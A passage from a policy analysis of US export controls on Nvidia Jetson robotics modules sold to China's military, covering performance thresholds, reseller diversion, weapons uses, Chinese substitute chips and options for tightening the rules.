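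Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether the purchases have continued. In March 2025, Beijing introduced rules restricting what people can say or publish about the military, according to Kharon. Some buyers' names are also hidden in official procurement data. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) says this is generally a sign of a sensitive, state-controlled organization. It found that at least 23 of Nvidia's Chinese partner companies had won bids since 2022 from buyers that were on the Entity List, belonged to sanctioned defense contractors or had their names hidden. One of the partners won a $12,500 contract in 2024 to supply a computer workstation to a PLA unit, but the record doesn't show whether the workstation had any Nvidia parts.

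If fewer notices named Jetson after March 2025, the military could have bought fewer modules, used more Chinese chips or disclosed less. An increase would be easier to interpret because it would have happened despite the tighter rules.

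## Do US export controls reach Jetson modules, and should they?

Selling a Jetson to the PLA very probably requires a US export licence, but selling one to almost anybody else in China doesn't. The US Commerce Department restricts chips partly by speed and partly by buyer. All four main Jetson modules fall below its speed thresholds. Its restrictions on military buyers are broad enough to cover Jetsons, but they only work if somebody in the supply chain knows the buyer is military.

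### Too slow to count

Entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the department's catalogue of restricted goods, covers advanced AI chips. In October 2023 Commerce began rating them by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

A chip scores 800 if it performs 100 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 50 trillion on 16-bit numbers. This scoring method removes most of the distortion in Nvidia's advertised speeds. Commerce also ignores sparsity and uses whichever number format gives the highest score. Under the 2023 text, a chip that scores below 4,800 is exempt if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centers.

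| Module | Calculation | TPP | Share of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TX2 | 1.33 × 16 | 21 | 0.4% |
| AGX Xavier | 32 × 8 | 256 | 5% |
| AGX Orin 64GB | 138 × 8 | 1,104 | 23% |
| Thor T5000 | 1,035 × 4 | 4,140 | 86% |

The limit is just below the score of Nvidia's A100, which is 4,992. It also covers the fastest gaming hardware. Nvidia expected the RTX 4090 graphics card to need a licence, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Confirms New US Controls Will Affect Some of Its Chips, Products* (2023). Nvidia then released a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D. A future Jetson would exceed the limit if it were 16% faster than Thor, and Nvidia could make a slower version of that for China too.

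Thor is exempt only because Nvidia sells it for robots. For a data-center chip, control can start at a TPP of 2,400, if the chip also packs at least 1.6 points of TPP into each square millimetre. To stay under that density, Thor's chip would have to be larger than

4,140 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 2,590 square millimetres,

which is about three times the largest chip that today's lithography machines can print in one piece. The older modules don't need the exemption, because even the AGX Orin scores too low for the data-center thresholds.

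Thor's TPP is 83% of an A100's and well above that of the H20, the data-center chip that PLA units asked for in 2025. Thor would still be a poor substitute for either chip. TPP leaves out memory speed, which matters a great deal for running language models, and the A100 reads its memory more than five times as fast as Thor.

### Who is buying

Sales to the PLA come under the military end-user rule, which Commerce widened on June 29, 2020, about three months into the eight months that CSET's first study covers. Until then, the rule for China had applied only to goods for a military use. The change extended it to military users, whatever they planned to do with the goods, and to a longer list of everyday technology. A buyer can count as a military user without being on any published list. China's armed services count, and so does a company whose work supports military uses, such as a missile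 maker.

The longer list includes general-purpose chips (category 3A991), computers (4A994) and mass-market products with encryption (5A992). A Jetson is a small computer with encryption hardware, so it should fall into one of these categories. If so, a PLA unit has needed a licence to buy even a TX2 since mid-2020, and Commerce's policy was to refuse by default.

CASC's subsidiary ordered its TX1s that August. The reseller, Beijing Hengsheng, would therefore have needed a US licence to hand them over, because American law treats a transfer within China much like an export. It seems unlikely that anyone applied for one, but outsiders can't check because Commerce keeps individual licences confidential.

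US export law covers anything shipped from the United States, but only some goods made elsewhere. A module built in Asia and shipped directly to China may be outside the law unless controlled American parts and software make up more than a quarter of its value. Commerce extended the law to foreign-made chips that meet the 3A090 thresholds, but it didn't add a similar extension to the military end-user rule in 2020. The licence requirement is therefore less certain for a Jetson shipped from an Asian warehouse than for one shipped from California.

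Two other rules may apply:

- The Entity List generally requires a licence for everything covered by US export law, however ordinary. It would stop a legal sale of a TX2 to a listed company.
- Another rule covers any item that the exporter knows is for a Chinese missile or drone with a range of 300 kilometres or more.

A company can be on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies and still buy Jetsons, because the list doesn't itself ban exports. Unitree is on the list, as 台灣大紀元's *輝達與宇樹合造機器人 分析：美管制或再升級* notes, but it is also Nvidia's partner on the H2 humanoid. The listing should still make a careful seller ask what Unitree's customers do with the robots.

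### How a reseller defeats the rule

Suppose a PLA laboratory wants ten AGX Orin developer kits, which would cost about 170,000 yuan ($25,000) at the distributor RS's price. The laboratory publishes a tender, and a five-person trading company in Beijing wins it. The company orders the kits online and tells the distributor that they are for a robotics course. Nvidia sees only a sale to an established distributor, which in turn sees only a small order from a private company that isn't on any restricted-party list. Of the three sellers, only the trading company knows the kits are for the laboratory, and it has good reason not to tell the others.

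The law does cover willful blindness. An exporter "knows" a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, so it can't ignore an order from an army email address. But a normal order for ten kits gives the distributor no reason to be suspicious. The trading company may be breaking American law when it delivers the kits, but if it has no office, bank account or staff in the United States, Commerce can do little beyond putting it on the Entity List.

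Indirect buyers have been a problem even for the much stricter controls on data-center chips. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials worried about Chinese firms acquiring banned chips through their overseas subsidiaries. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China. Distributors in China sell Jetson modules openly, so buyers there don't need to smuggle them.

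### The proposal of November 2026

American officials are considering stricter export controls on Jetson processors, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia’s Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026), published on November 30. Officials haven't decided which models to cover, if any, but the article mentions the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin as possibilities.

This short article is thin evidence for a change in policy, because it doesn't identify the officials, their department or a document. The models it mentions are also odd choices for a rule based on speed. The original Jetson Nano, from 2019, has a TPP of about 8, far below that of a modern phone. "Jetson Nano" could be loose wording for the newer Orin Nano, which has a TPP of about 270. The article doesn't mention Thor, the fastest module and the easiest to justify controlling.

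Washington's confirmed measures that month concerned data centers. On November 16, Commerce issued an interim rule to stop restricted buyers from using advanced chips remotely through data centers in other countries, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI*. The rule is irrelevant to drones, which have to carry their computers onboard.

The December 3 Senate hearing was about export controls in general, and EconoTimes notes that the official announcement didn't list Jetson as a topic. The chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that the door be "slammed shut" on advanced chips going to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, put the aim more broadly, saying she had never met an American who wanted to let the Chinese military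 use America's own AI technology against it. A Jetson in a Chinese attack drone would fit Warren's description better than most of the data-center chips in dispute.

### Weapons that need one module

The best reason to control Jetsons is that they can be built into weapons. A data-center accelerator may help an army train a model or simulate a radar signature, but it stays in a building. Ukraine has reported an Orin module in a Russian S-71 missile. In 2025, its military intelligence service also reported finding a Jetson Orin in the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can look for targets on its own. That module was in a minicomputer from the Chinese company Leetop.

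Russia's experience also suggests how little a ban may achieve. The United States has blocked nearly all chip exports to Russia since 2022, but Jetson modules still got there. Supporters of controls can answer that Russia could easily get around the ban because Jetsons remained freely available in China, and that restrictions on China would make this harder. But the PLA could then buy through Southeast Asia or the Gulf in the same way, and the modules are small enough to carry dozens in a suitcase.

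Restricting a small robot computer could be consistent with letting China buy far more powerful hardware, because the government can examine a customer that wants a thousand H200s but nobody examines one buying ten Jetsons. Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* describes a move to case-by-case review for some advanced chips. President Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, whose TPP is nearly four times Thor's, to approved customers in return for a 25% fee.

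Export controls on Jetson modules would hurt many civilian users. A factory or warehouse robot may rely on years of software written for Nvidia's hardware. According to EconoTimes, moving to another platform would mean revising that software, optimizing the models again and testing everything. Robot makers with large product lines would have to do most of this work, while a military laboratory that needs ten modules could avoid it by paying a reseller more. A badly designed control could therefore hinder China's development of farm robots more than its development of weapons.

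### What China could use instead

Chinese engineers already have alternatives to Jetson. Rockchip's RK3588, a cheap processor common in small computers, is rated at 6 TOPS on its neural-network unit. D-Robotics, a spin-off of the Chinese car-chip company Horizon Robotics, sells a robot computer called the RDK S100 that is rated at 80 TOPS, between Nvidia's AGX Xavier and AGX Orin.

The cheap chip may be enough for a simple drone. An RK3588 could run the YOLOv3 detector at 30 frames a second if the software reached a third of the chip's peak speed. That is plausible, since the KU Leuven group eventually reached more than two-thirds of peak speed on a TX2. The RDK S100 has far more computing power, enough for sharper images or several cameras.

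Software makes it harder to replace a Jetson with a Chinese chip than hardware does. Nvidia's modules run CUDA, the programming system that AI researchers also use on desktop and server GPUs, so a network trained on a workstation will usually run on a Jetson with few changes. To use a Chinese chip, an engineer has to convert the network with the manufacturer's own tools, usually shorten its numbers to 8 bits, and then check that it still recognizes objects. If the chip doesn't support one of the network's steps, its ordinary processor cores have to run that step, which can be much slower. Converting a standard detector may take days. A new research model for controlling a robot could take far longer, and some may not be worth converting.

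This makes controls less useful against simple weapons, which can use cheap chips, than against advanced robots, which need something like Thor. Controls could also backfire. CSET itself has warned that cutting China off could speed up the growth of its chip industry. If every Chinese robot company had to stop using Nvidia, Rockchip and D-Robotics would gain customers, money and a larger community of programmers. But China is already pushing its companies toward domestic chips, and many PLA requests require domestic technology even though Jetsons are freely available. That weakens the warning for military buyers, but civilian robot makers are a much bigger market, and plenty of them still choose Nvidia.

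### Three ways to stop the order for ten kits

**A lower speed limit** is the only one of the three measures that doesn't depend on knowing the real buyer. If Commerce dropped the limit from 4,800 to below the AGX Orin's 1,104, the distributor would need a licence to sell any AGX Orin in China, and the trading company's online order would fail.

But lowering the limit would mean that many consumer products need licences too. Nvidia's RTX 5070, a mid-range gaming card, scores about 1,980. A limit that covered the AGX Xavier would have to be below 256, so it would also cover Sony's PlayStation 5, which scores about 330. Commerce could avoid this by naming embedded robot modules instead of lowering the limit. The laboratory might then use a gaming laptop's processor in a ground vehicle, although that processor would be too heavy and use too much power for a small drone.

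A limit of 4,000 would be easier to defend. It would cover Thor and a few of the fastest gaming cards, but not Orin or older modules. It would not affect the ten kits in this example or the type of module that Ukraine found in Russian weapons.

Adding more intermediaries to the Entity List would give distributors names to check, with little extra work. But the listings would often come too late, because an analyst usually learns about a reseller from an award notice, after it has won the contract, and most suppliers in CSET's 2020 collection won only one AI contract. Commerce didn't list Sitonholy until April 2024, four years after the company won its Academy of Military Sciences contract. In that time, the owner of a five-person trading company could close it and open a new one several times.

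Commerce could list addresses as well as names. In June 2024 it listed eight addresses in Hong Kong, so even a new company using one of them needs a licence. Doing the same in this case might catch some of the firms that share Beijing Hengsheng's contact details, along with any honest companies among them.

**Distributor checks and serial numbers** would leave civilian sales legal but create a record of them. The distributor would ask for the final user's name, note each module's serial number and report suspicious orders. The trading company could still lie about the robotics course, but if a module later turned up in a weapon, investigators could trace it to the first buyer and stop that company from getting more.

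Congress is considering the Chip Security Act for larger chips. It would require manufacturers to track advanced processors and tell the government if they suspect diversion, according to 中财网's *英伟达CEO辞职后 美国拟大幅收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026). The article also reports the chip industry's objection that tracking would be expensive. The expense would be harder to justify for Jetsons. If checking each device cost $100, it would add about 0.3% to the price of a $30,000 data-center chip but 4% to a $2,500 Jetson kit.

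Nvidia already has a tracking tool for servers, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers verify where their products are. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that it would require a group of cloud companies outside the United States to use it. The software covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, and Nvidia also inspects some customers' sites after delivery. Neither method would work well for drones, because they move around and may never connect to the internet, while servers stay in one place and are nearly always online. Huang told the Senate in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that no company could stop smuggling alone, and he was discussing chips that are much easier to find than those in drones.

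A remote kill switch could in theory disable a stolen module, but only if the module could receive the signal. Nvidia opposes kill switches in all its chips because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). That objection is especially serious for Jetson modules, which may be steering delivery robots or running medical devices.

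Checks would work better if distributors concentrated on large orders, although small ones like the laboratory's ten kits would still get through. A company that wants 500 Orin modules should be able to show what it is building, and a visit to its factory would cost little compared with the sale.
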